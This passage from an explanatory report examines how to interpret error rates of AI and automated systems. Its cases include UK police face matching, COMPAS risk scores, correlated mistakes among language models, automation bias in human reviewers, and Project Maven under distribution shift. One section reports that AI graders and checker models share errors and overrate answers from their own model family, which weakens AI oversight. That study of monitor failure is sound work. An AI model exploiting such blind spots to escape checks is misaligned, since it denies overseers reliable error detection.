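Much of the problem came from where the chatbots set their thresholds. They ranked the cases by urgency in similar ways but used different cutoffs between levels, and those that missed fewer emergencies tended to be more overcautious. When Weilnhammer and colleagues adjusted each chatbot's levels, accuracy improved on reworded versions of the same cases, and missed emergencies didn't increase. They haven't shown that the adjustment would work on new cases.

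### How an average hides a group

Even a correctly weighted total doesn't show who bears the errors. British police can compare a photo of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the software the police use, version 5.5 of a product from the German company Cognitec. The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, searched for photos of 401 volunteers among about 180,000 custody photos, which included equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of men and women.

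In 3,513 searches the volunteer had a photo in the database, and in 3,914 the volunteer didn't. In the second kind of search, any match above the threshold is false. The table gives the share of those searches that produced a false match.

| Group | Threshold 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| White | 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
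| Asian | 0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| Black | 0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the average false-positive rate of 2.7% greatly overstates the rate for white people and greatly understates the rate for Black women. The 5.5% rate for Black people is itself an average of very different rates for women and men. An average also depends on how many people from each group are in the test. If the searches had matched the ethnic make-up of England and Wales, which is about 82% white, the overall rate would have been about 0.7%, even though no group's rate had improved.

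Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at some settings. The published rates at the 0.8 setting, 9.9% and 0.1%, match that ratio, but the white women's rate probably comes from a single false match. One more would have roughly halved the ratio. Even so, the gap is too large to be due to chance.

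At the high threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches, but it missed 13% of the Black volunteers who were in the database, compared with 9% of the white volunteers and 2% of the Asian volunteers. The test also doesn't rule out false matches at this threshold. Only 60 Black women took part, and if all the photos of one person count as a single trial, Black women's true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 5%.

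In these searches, a false match could make someone in the database a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. Most false matches come from the same group as the person in the search photo, so who is at risk depends on the choice of search photos as well as the software. The laboratory estimated the effect of search photos that followed the pattern of police arrests, at a threshold of 0.7. Black women would appear in about 1% of the photos but make up 9% of the top false matches, while white men would appear in 69% of the photos and make up 29% of those matches.

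The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that, at the setting police use, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches if that person was in the database. This figure is a sensitivity, so it doesn't measure false matches, which the *Summary* says are more likely for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". In the laboratory's results, the software found more than 99% of people only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower. At 0.8, about one in ten searches for a Black woman who wasn't in the database produced a false match, and the rate was higher at lower thresholds.

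### The dispute over the police threshold

Police chiefs had already argued over how to weigh these errors. Wilding and Boffey report that the chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered forces to use a higher threshold, which greatly reduced it. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month. Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the database for the National Police Chiefs' Council, told DESIblitz that the aim was to "best protect the public from those who could cause harm".

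The drop from 56% to 14% doesn't show how much protection the public would have lost, because the figures include both correct and false matches. At the roughly 25,000 searches a month that the Home Office says police make, the higher threshold would have removed possible matches from about 10,500 searches a month. Police would have lost little and avoided a lot of wasted work if most of those matches were false, but a large number of suspects would have gone unidentified if many were correct. Without a count of the correct matches, nobody can calculate the ratio at which the higher threshold becomes the better choice.

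The laboratory's results are a poor guide to how many correct matches police would lose by raising the threshold. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 reduced the share of people found by only 7.9 percentage points, from 99.8% to 91.9%, but the volunteers' photos were mostly sharp and well posed. Police often search with stills from security cameras, which may score much lower even when the match is correct. A sample of past searches in which investigators later confirmed the suspect's identity would give a better estimate.

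The process also left out people who should have had a say. Parallel Parliament's *Police* records that Home Office ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024. The data protection regulator heard about it only a year later, according to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office and police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use, so outsiders can't check what weights it implies for different errors.

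The Home Office says in its defence that trained staff review every match and that police treat a match as a lead, not as evidence. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. A year later, police inspectors found that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on matches.

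Better software can make the argument over how to weigh different errors less important. Cognitec told Biometric Update (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*) that later versions of its software are more accurate and much less biased. The Home Office plans to replace the software with a system from the French company Idemia, and its *Summary* (2025) of a test of that system reports that it can search accurately at settings with no significant differences between groups. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the system found 100% of people and made no false matches in any group, across a range of thresholds. The same caution about small groups and good photos applies here, but if the results hold up in use, police would no longer have to choose between finding suspects and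 protecting Black women from false matches.

### Why the error rates can't all be equal

An official might respond to unequal error rates by requiring equal ones. That is impossible in some cases, as Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*. For any group, the four quantities are linked by an identity:

false-positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − miss rate)

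The miss rate is one minus the sensitivity, so this is the same formula that gave the highest tolerable false-positive rate for a rare target. If two groups have the same PPV and miss rate, only the base-rate term can differ, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false-positive rate.

Suppose a court uses a tool to predict who will commit another crime. In one group, 30% of people will reoffend, and in another, 60% will. In both groups, 70% of the people the tool flags will reoffend, and the tool misses 30% of those who will.

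| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 30% | Base rate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 300 | 600 |
| Correctly flagged | 210 | 420 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 180 |
| Won't reoffend | 700 | 400 |
| False-positive rate | 12.9% | 45% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each. But a person who won't reoffend is three and a half times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the group with the higher base rate, because that group has twice as many false alarms among fewer people who won't reoffend.

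Lowering the group's false-positive rate to 12.9% would make its PPV or its miss rate unequal to that of other groups. If the PPV stayed at 70%, the tool would have to miss 80% of the group's reoffenders. If the miss rate stayed at 30%, the PPV would have to rise to 89%, so a flag would be stronger evidence against a person from that group than against anyone else. All three measures can be equal across groups only if the base rates are equal or the tool never raises a false alarm.

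The identity can't explain why the software performed worse for Black women in the police face-matching test. The laboratory measured false matches only in searches for people who weren't in the database, so differences in base rates couldn't have caused the gap.

### The COMPAS dispute

Chouldechova was responding to an argument about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they faced a new charge within two years. These figures count anyone with a medium or high score as flagged.

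| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have received a low score. The similar accuracy figures don't show this difference because they count false alarms and misses together.

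*COMPAS Risk Scales* (Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, 2016) was the reply from Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS. It argued that a judge sees the score but doesn't know the outcome, so the fair test is whether a given score indicates the same risk of reoffending for everyone. The tool did reasonably well on that test, since about six in ten flagged people in each group went on to reoffend.

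Both sides calculated correctly but used different denominators, much as the Metropolitan Police and its critics did over false alerts. A defendant who won't reoffend cares about the false-positive rate, and a judge deciding how to treat a flagged defendant cares about the PPV. The identity shows that the difference in base rates alone could have produced most of the gap in false-positive rates. If COMPAS had had its overall PPV of 62% and its overall miss rate of 35% in both groups, the false-positive rates would still have been about 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

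In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) defend using a single risk threshold for everyone. Equalising false-positive rates would usually mean treating people with the same estimated risk differently because of their race. It could also mean releasing defendants who are more dangerous than some who stay in jail, and their victims might come from the communities the change was meant to help.

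This defence depends on accurate risk estimates, but COMPAS was judged against new charges rather than new crimes. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same behaviour, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. A PPV that is equal for charges could then be unequal for crimes, and more of the flagged Black defendants could be no more dangerous than white defendants with lower scores.

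The choice between these measures should depend on what happens to the people the tool flags. If a flag can keep someone in jail, the official needs to know how often the tool flags people who would not have reoffended, even if its PPV is high. If a flag instead brings an offer of housing or drug treatment, the greater harm is to people who needed help and didn't get it, so the miss rate matters more. By that measure, white defendants in Broward County would have been the worse-served group.

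## Correlated errors: shared models, second checks and human reviewers

Even if a system has the same error rate for every group, many of its errors may happen at once. For example, if a laboratory changed the units on a blood test, a triage system could misjudge hundreds of patients that day. Errors are correlated if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Correlation matters most when an official relies on a second system, or a person, to catch the first system's mistakes.

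### How correlation changes the number of errors

If p is the error rate, the correlation ρ between the errors on two decisions is

ρ = [probability that both are wrong − p²] / [p × (1 − p)]

The correlation ρ between two decisions' errors is 0 when the errors are independent, in which case both decisions are wrong with probability p², where p is the error rate. It is 1 when the two decisions are always right or wrong together. With an error rate of 5% and a ρ of 0.1, one wrong decision raises the chance that the other is wrong from 5% to 14.5%.

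The expected number of errors in n decisions is n × p, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how far the count strays from that average, does depend on it. Each decision contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and each decision's link with the n − 1 others contributes a further (n − 1) × ρ × p(1 − p). Adding these up gives

variance = n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For 1,000 decisions a day at a 5% error rate, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) grows quickly with ρ.

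| ρ | Expected errors per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 69 |
| 1 | 50 | 218 |

With independent errors, about 95% of days would have between 36 and 64 errors. When ρ is 0.1, the formula doesn't determine how the daily error counts are distributed, but statisticians often assume that each day has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution. On that assumption, about a third of days would have fewer than ten errors, one in six would have more than 100, and one in 20 would have more than 200.

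Correlation also makes short tests misleading. On the same assumption, a one-day test would show an error rate below the true 5% about two times in three. Adding more cases from the same day would barely help, because whatever raised or lowered the error rate that day would affect them too. Evaluators need separate error counts from many days and sites, and they cannot estimate ρ if a vendor reports only the total.

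### Second checks

A common safeguard is to have a second system check the cases that the first one clears, so that a true case gets through only if both miss it. If each system misses 5% of true cases independently, both will miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the general formula for two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂:

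joint error rate = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

The table applies it to two checkers that each miss 5%.

| ρ | Both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 86% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

At a ρ of 0.5, both checks miss about ten times as many true cases as multiplying their miss rates would predict. The second check still halves the misses, so it may be worth having even though it adds false alarms. But a vendor who multiplies the two miss rates is assuming that ρ is zero, and should have to show that this is true.

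### How often AI models make the same mistakes

For language models, ρ is usually well above zero. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second data set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

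The 60% leaves out how often two models are wrong at the same time, so it is not a value of ρ. Some of the agreement probably comes from questions with one especially tempting wrong option, so it needn't mean the models share a flaw. The cause makes little difference to someone who relies on one model to check another.

Kim and colleagues also found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more in their mistakes, even after accounting for shared developers and similar size. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models with a measure that allows for chance:

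similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The adjustment is necessary because two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but other accurate models are more likely to make the same ones.

Shared mistakes can also distort the error rate itself. Developers often use one model to grade another, and the grader will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. In tests by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B graded a smaller model from its own family as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama scored 51%. An official who receives an error rate should therefore ask whether an AI model supplied the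 reference labels.

Buying the checker from a different company may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

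This can happen because the joint error rate depends on both the second model's accuracy and how independent its errors are from the first model's. Lower accuracy can cancel out the benefit of greater independence. Across all the pairs tested, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a buyer learns much more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made each model.

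Part of that test doesn't require the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues suggest giving both models a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. This method misses shared errors where both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because without the right answers, those cases look the same as ones where both models are right.

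### Adding more checkers

Adding more checkers brings rapidly diminishing returns when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 short reasoning items, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, ρ, was 0.39. The formula that reduced 64 chatbot responses to about six independent cases gives a panel of k models k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] effective votes, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of models with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, although Kohli calculated that independent errors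 would have produced less than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But the results were similar when the panel had to choose the better of two chatbot answers. It was 93% accurate on that task and still worth only about two votes.

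A majority vote can do worse than its best member. On questions about Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which. In radiology, Wind and colleagues found that all three members of their ensembles chose the same wrong answer on about 6% of questions.

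The correlation between each pair of checkers doesn't determine how often three or more will fail together. Suppose three checkers review four cases and each gets two wrong. If the first fails on cases 1 and 2, the second on 1 and 3, and the third on 1 and 4, all three fail on case 1. If the third fails on cases 2 and 3 instead, the three never all fail on the same case. In both versions, each checker is wrong half the time and each pair shares exactly one error, so the error rates and pairwise correlations are identical.

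Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in the study were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the observed rate is 3.0% to 8.1%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. No vote or other method of choosing among the 67 answers could have been right on those 17 problems. Anyone who relies on several layers of checks should count directly how often all of them fail on the same case.

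### One model used by many institutions

When many institutions use the same model, its errors can repeatedly fall on the same people. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants, and everyone applies to all five. If the employers' errors are independent, one suitable applicant in 100,000 will get five wrongful rejections. If they share a model that always gives the same answer about the same person, one in ten will. Each employer's error rate is 10% either way, so auditing the employers separately wouldn't reveal the difference.

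Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) raised this problem in *Picking on the Same Person?*, and Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) extended the analysis to deployed systems in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. Both papers look at what happens to a person across all the systems they encounter. One measure from this research is the systemic exclusion rate, the share of applicants whom every employer rejects.

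Kim and colleagues estimated that rate by having 20 language models score real résumés for the same jobs. In their simulation, each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. If all the firms had used one model for the same job, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants and excluded the other 75%. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable, so these percentages are not error rates.

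A shared model can still reduce total harm if it is better than the models it replaces. Suppose the five employers could switch from independent systems that wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants to one shared system that wrongly rejects 5%. The totals for 100,000 suitable applicants would be:

| | Five independent systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 5% |
| Wrongful rejections | 50,000 | 25,000 |
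| Applicants wrongly rejected by all five | 1 | 5,000 |

The shared system makes half as many mistakes but shuts 5,000 people out completely. Which system is worse depends on whether each additional mistake does a person about the same harm. Two needless police stops are roughly twice as bad as one, so the total number of mistakes may be the right measure there. But a job applicant usually needs only one employer to say yes, so the fifth rejection does far more damage than the first.

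The labour market complicates this further, because a firm that rejects one applicant usually hires another. Peng and Garg (2024) argued in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* that similar numbers of people will find work whether or not firms share a model, and that those who receive several offers can choose the job they like best. Kim and colleagues' simulation of 60 applicants and 30 vacancies supported this. When all firms used the same model, the people hired got jobs they liked more, and applicants who could send only a few applications were at less of a disadvantage. With a shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one made someone about twice as likely to be hired, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

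The firms did worst at hiring the strongest candidates when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a recent model from one of several companies, even though these models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models. Accuracy mattered more than diversity here, but the result rests on only 30 hand-rated résumés. An official considering a shared system should at least ask how many people it would wrong at every institution that uses it, and whether those people could get a decision that doesn't depend on the same model.

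### Human reviewers

People may be more independent checkers than other models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from other research. That range also describes people who made their own forecasts, whereas a reviewer who sees the system's answer first may adopt its mistakes, a tendency called automation bias.

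*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured this bias in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 young people with some university education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

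In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. Both figures include rounds in which the advice was right and couldn't have misled anyone. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 18.2% and 8.3%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. These higher rates are the relevant ones for judging whether a reviewer will catch a system's mistakes.

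The cadets' advantage may be even larger than it looks, because only someone who starts with a right answer can abandon it for a wrong one. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If their first answers were as accurate in the main test, the public abandoned a right answer after wrong advice about a third of the time, and the cadets about a tenth of the time.

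Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of rounds. That figure is harder to interpret because, judging by the number of rounds counted, it may include every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the participant already agreed with the AI. If so, many of these "rejections" were participants keeping a correct answer.

The cadets' training may explain why they did better, but the experiment can't establish this. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar, and the cadets knew more about AI. Neither group was making decisions in combat. (The Lavender reports described reviews of about 20 seconds, although Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong.)

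People with clinical training had a similar problem. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated how worried they were about a series of patients. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, but the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. Showing them the relevant patient data alongside the prediction did little to prevent this decline, even when the data contradicted the AI.

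A more accurate tool won't necessarily make people better at checking its output. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors when a tool was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct outputs in a row has little reason to check the next one closely.

### A judge with a risk score

A tool can also change people's decisions without improving them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash to be released or can go free on a promise to return. In a random half of cases, the judge also saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a score that estimates whether the person will miss court or commit a new crime.

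Nobody can count all of a judge's mistakes directly, because nobody knows what a person who had to post cash bail would have done without it. Because cases are randomly assigned, the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released without bail. If the score helps, fewer of the people the judge releases without bail should go on to offend, or fewer harmless people should have to post bail. The researchers can therefore estimate how much the score changes the error rate, but not the error rate itself.

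Interim data from 1,891 cases showed no significant improvement. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in about 30% of cases without seeing it and 25% after seeing it, so it did have some influence. But the judge's error rate stayed about the same for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes.

Following the score automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. For new violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge alone was clearly better than the score alone if unnecessary bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone without bail. The score alone wasn't clearly better at any weighting they tried, from 0.01 to 100. A county therefore can't assume that a risk score will improve decisions just because a judge reads it, though these results cover one county and a simple scoring formula, so they don't show how a judge would do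 with a better tool.

### Chatbots and the people who use them

A system's own performance can differ greatly from what people achieve with it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems they might face at home. They asked them to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbot models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or their usual method, which was often an internet search.

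| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used the chatbots were no better at choosing what to do than those who used their normal methods, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition.

The information got lost in two places. First, when the researchers gave a chatbot the full description, it nearly always named a relevant condition, but in conversations with participants it did so only 66% to 73% of the time. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the participant's first message left out important details. Second, even when the chatbot named a relevant condition, many participants didn't include it in their final answer. The chatbots mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, only a third of which were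 correct, and the conditions participants chose were not much more likely to be correct.

The chatbots also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. A chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But the trial still shows why testing the chatbot alone isn't enough. The models' scores on standard medical exam questions didn't predict how well people would do with them. Simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results were only weakly related to the real ones.

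### Measuring the person and the system together

An official who relies on human review therefore needs an error rate for the person and system working together. For a yes-or-no decision in which a reviewer can accept or overturn each output, that rate is

joint error rate = system's error rate × share of wrong outputs accepted + (1 − system's error rate) × share of right outputs overturned

Suppose a system is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases. If reviewers accept 20% of its wrong outputs and overturn 1% of its right ones, there are 100 + 95 = 195 errors after review, and the error rate falls from 5% to about 2%. If they accept 60% of the wrong outputs and overturn 5% of the right ones, review increases the number of errors to 300 + 475 = 775, and the error rate rises to about 8%.

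Testers can measure both shares by giving outputs with known answers to the people who will do the reviewing, with the time and workload they will really have. They should keep wrong outputs about as rare as they will be in use, even though this makes the test longer. If half the outputs in the test are wrong, reviewers will soon become suspicious and more vigilant than they are likely to be after months of mostly correct answers.

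### Teams of AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can also work in teams, where one agent may copy or build on another's work. Suppose each of 100 agents makes a particular mistake 2% of the time when it works alone. If the agents work independently, about two will make the mistake in a typical run, and it is very unlikely that more than six will.

If all the agents copy the first one, all 100 make the mistake in about one run in 50, and none make it in the other runs. The average is still two mistakes per run. But if a mistake by any agent spreads to the whole team, all 100 make it in about 87% of runs, because that is the chance that at least one agent makes it on its own.

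Real teams will probably fall between these extremes, and testing agents individually can't show where. A company that plans to run 100 agents together needs to test them as a team, more than once, and report the worst runs as well as the average.

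## Distribution shift: when conditions in use differ from the test

Even a test of a whole team of agents and its human reviewers measures performance only under the test's conditions. A hospital may treat older patients than the hospital where the developer ran the test, or an army may take software tested in a desert into a forest. Researchers call this difference between test cases and cases in use "distribution shift." An official only has to recalculate a few figures after some shifts, but after others nobody can trust any figure in the approval file until someone runs a new test.

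### Three kinds of change

Write x for the information a system receives about a case and y for the truth it is trying to determine, such as whether a patient has sepsis. The probability of seeing a particular x and y together splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x) is how common an input x is, and P(y | x) is the chance of the outcome y among cases with that input. P(y) is the base rate of the outcome, and P(x | y) describes what true cases and non-cases look like.

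If only P(x) changes, the mix of cases is different, but a given set of symptoms still carries the same risk. Suppose a triage model finds 90% of critically ill patients under 65 and 60% of older ones, whose symptoms are often less obvious. If two-thirds of the critically ill patients in the test were under 65, its overall sensitivity was 80%. At a hospital where only one-third of critically ill patients are under 65, its overall sensitivity will be 70%, although its sensitivity within each age group is unchanged.

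A change in the base rate is easier to handle, because anyone who knows the new rate can calculate the effects without a new test, provided that true cases and non-cases each look the same as before. At a threshold of 0.7, the invented triage model from the first section has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. If a flu epidemic raises the share of critically ill patients from 1% to 3%, the sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same, but the PPV rises from 21% to 45% and the error rate from 3.2% to 3.5%. The model's predicted probabilities also become too low, so a patient with a predicted risk of 5% has an actual risk of about 14%.

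A change in P(y | x) is the most troublesome, because the same evidence then means something different. Suppose militants began giving their phones to relatives more often, a habit that reportedly caused many of Lavender's mistakes. Phone data that used to indicate a militant would more often come from a relative, even though the data might look normal.

| What changes | Figures that still hold | Figures that may be wrong |
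|---|---|---|
| Mix of inputs | Accuracy within each kind of case | Error rate, sensitivity, specificity, PPV, AUROC |
| Base rate | Sensitivity, specificity, AUROC | Error rate, PPV, calibration, net benefit |
| Relation between inputs and outcome | None that an official can rely on | All of them |

Real changes of setting usually combine these. An army that moves from one country to another meets new landscapes and new vehicles, and the vehicles it is looking for may be rarer. (A system can also cause a shift itself, through a feedback loop.)

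### Overall accuracy is an average over conditions

A system's overall accuracy depends on how often each condition occurs:

overall accuracy = sum of (share of cases in each condition × accuracy in that condition)

Suppose image-recognition software is 75% accurate in clear weather and 30% accurate in snow.

| Share of images with snow | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| One-third | 60% |
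| Half | 52.5% |
| 80% | 39% |
| All | 30% |

If a third of the test images show snow, the developer will correctly report 60% accuracy. In a winter deployment where 80% of images show snow, the same software will be right 39% of the time. A commander could have predicted this drop from a weather forecast and separate accuracy figures for images with and without snow. The 60% figure alone would not have been enough, because software that is 60% accurate in every kind of weather would have the same test result.

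Average accuracy can also fall while the software improves. If engineers raise its accuracy to 80% in clear weather and 40% in snow, it will be right 48% of the time in the winter deployment. That is lower than the original 60%, although the new version is more accurate in both conditions.

The formula can't give the accuracy for a condition the test left out. If a fifth of the images in a deployment show fog, and the test included none, the software might get all the foggy images right or all of them wrong. If its accuracy on the other four-fifths is 60%, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 48% to 68%.

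### Project Maven in new terrain

These invented figures resemble the best-known ones for Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite images. According to a summary carried by the news distributor Nordot, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was closer to 60%, and only 30% in snow. A reader can't work out Maven's accuracy in clear weather without knowing what share of the images behind the 60% were snowy. The figures also don't include how often the soldiers or the software mistook something else for a tank.

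Earlier reports of Maven's accuracy varied widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* puts it at about 80% a week into the first combat trials, in December 2017. The military deployed Maven in Somalia that same month, and more than half of the early detections there were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book about the programme. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy fell to 30% or lower when the military used the algorithms in the Philippines, and that detection scores in Ukraine fell to between 10% and 30%.

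| Setting | Reported performance |
|---|---|
| Middle East, December 2017 | About 80% accurate |
| Somalia, early use | Fewer than half of detections correct |
| Philippines | 30% accurate or lower |
| Ukraine, before retraining | Detection scores of 10% to 30% |
| Bloomberg's figures, 2024 | About 60% for tanks, 30% in snow |

The rows don't all measure the same thing. The Somalia figure is a PPV, while the others could be sensitivities or another kind of score. But the falls in the Philippines and Ukraine are so large that differences in measurement are unlikely to explain them.

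In Manson's account, the algorithms had become good enough in desert conditions, but in the Philippines the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine, they failed to recognise objects in snow. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, so the military couldn't use them to check whether a strike had worked. A person can still recognise a tank in snow, but software trained on desert images may have learned to rely on how a tank stands out against sand.

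The military dealt with the problem in Ukraine by collecting satellite images of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and having its suppliers retrain the algorithms. Scores then began to recover, but Manson points out that this took time, which an army may not have in the opening days of a war. Retraining also requires labelled data, and *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. By May 2022, Kraus writes, an American army corps was frequently passing the locations of possible targets to Ukraine, and on its busiest day it passed on 267 with Maven's help, though that count doesn't measure the software's accuracy.

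Reports disagree about how well the algorithms work in deserts. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that accuracy fell below 30% in desert terrain such as western Iraq, where the weather can change a landscape abruptly. Manson describes deserts as the place where the algorithms first worked well. Both could be right, since a desert looks very different on a clear day and after a dust storm. A test that treats "desert" as one condition would hide any difference in accuracy between the two.

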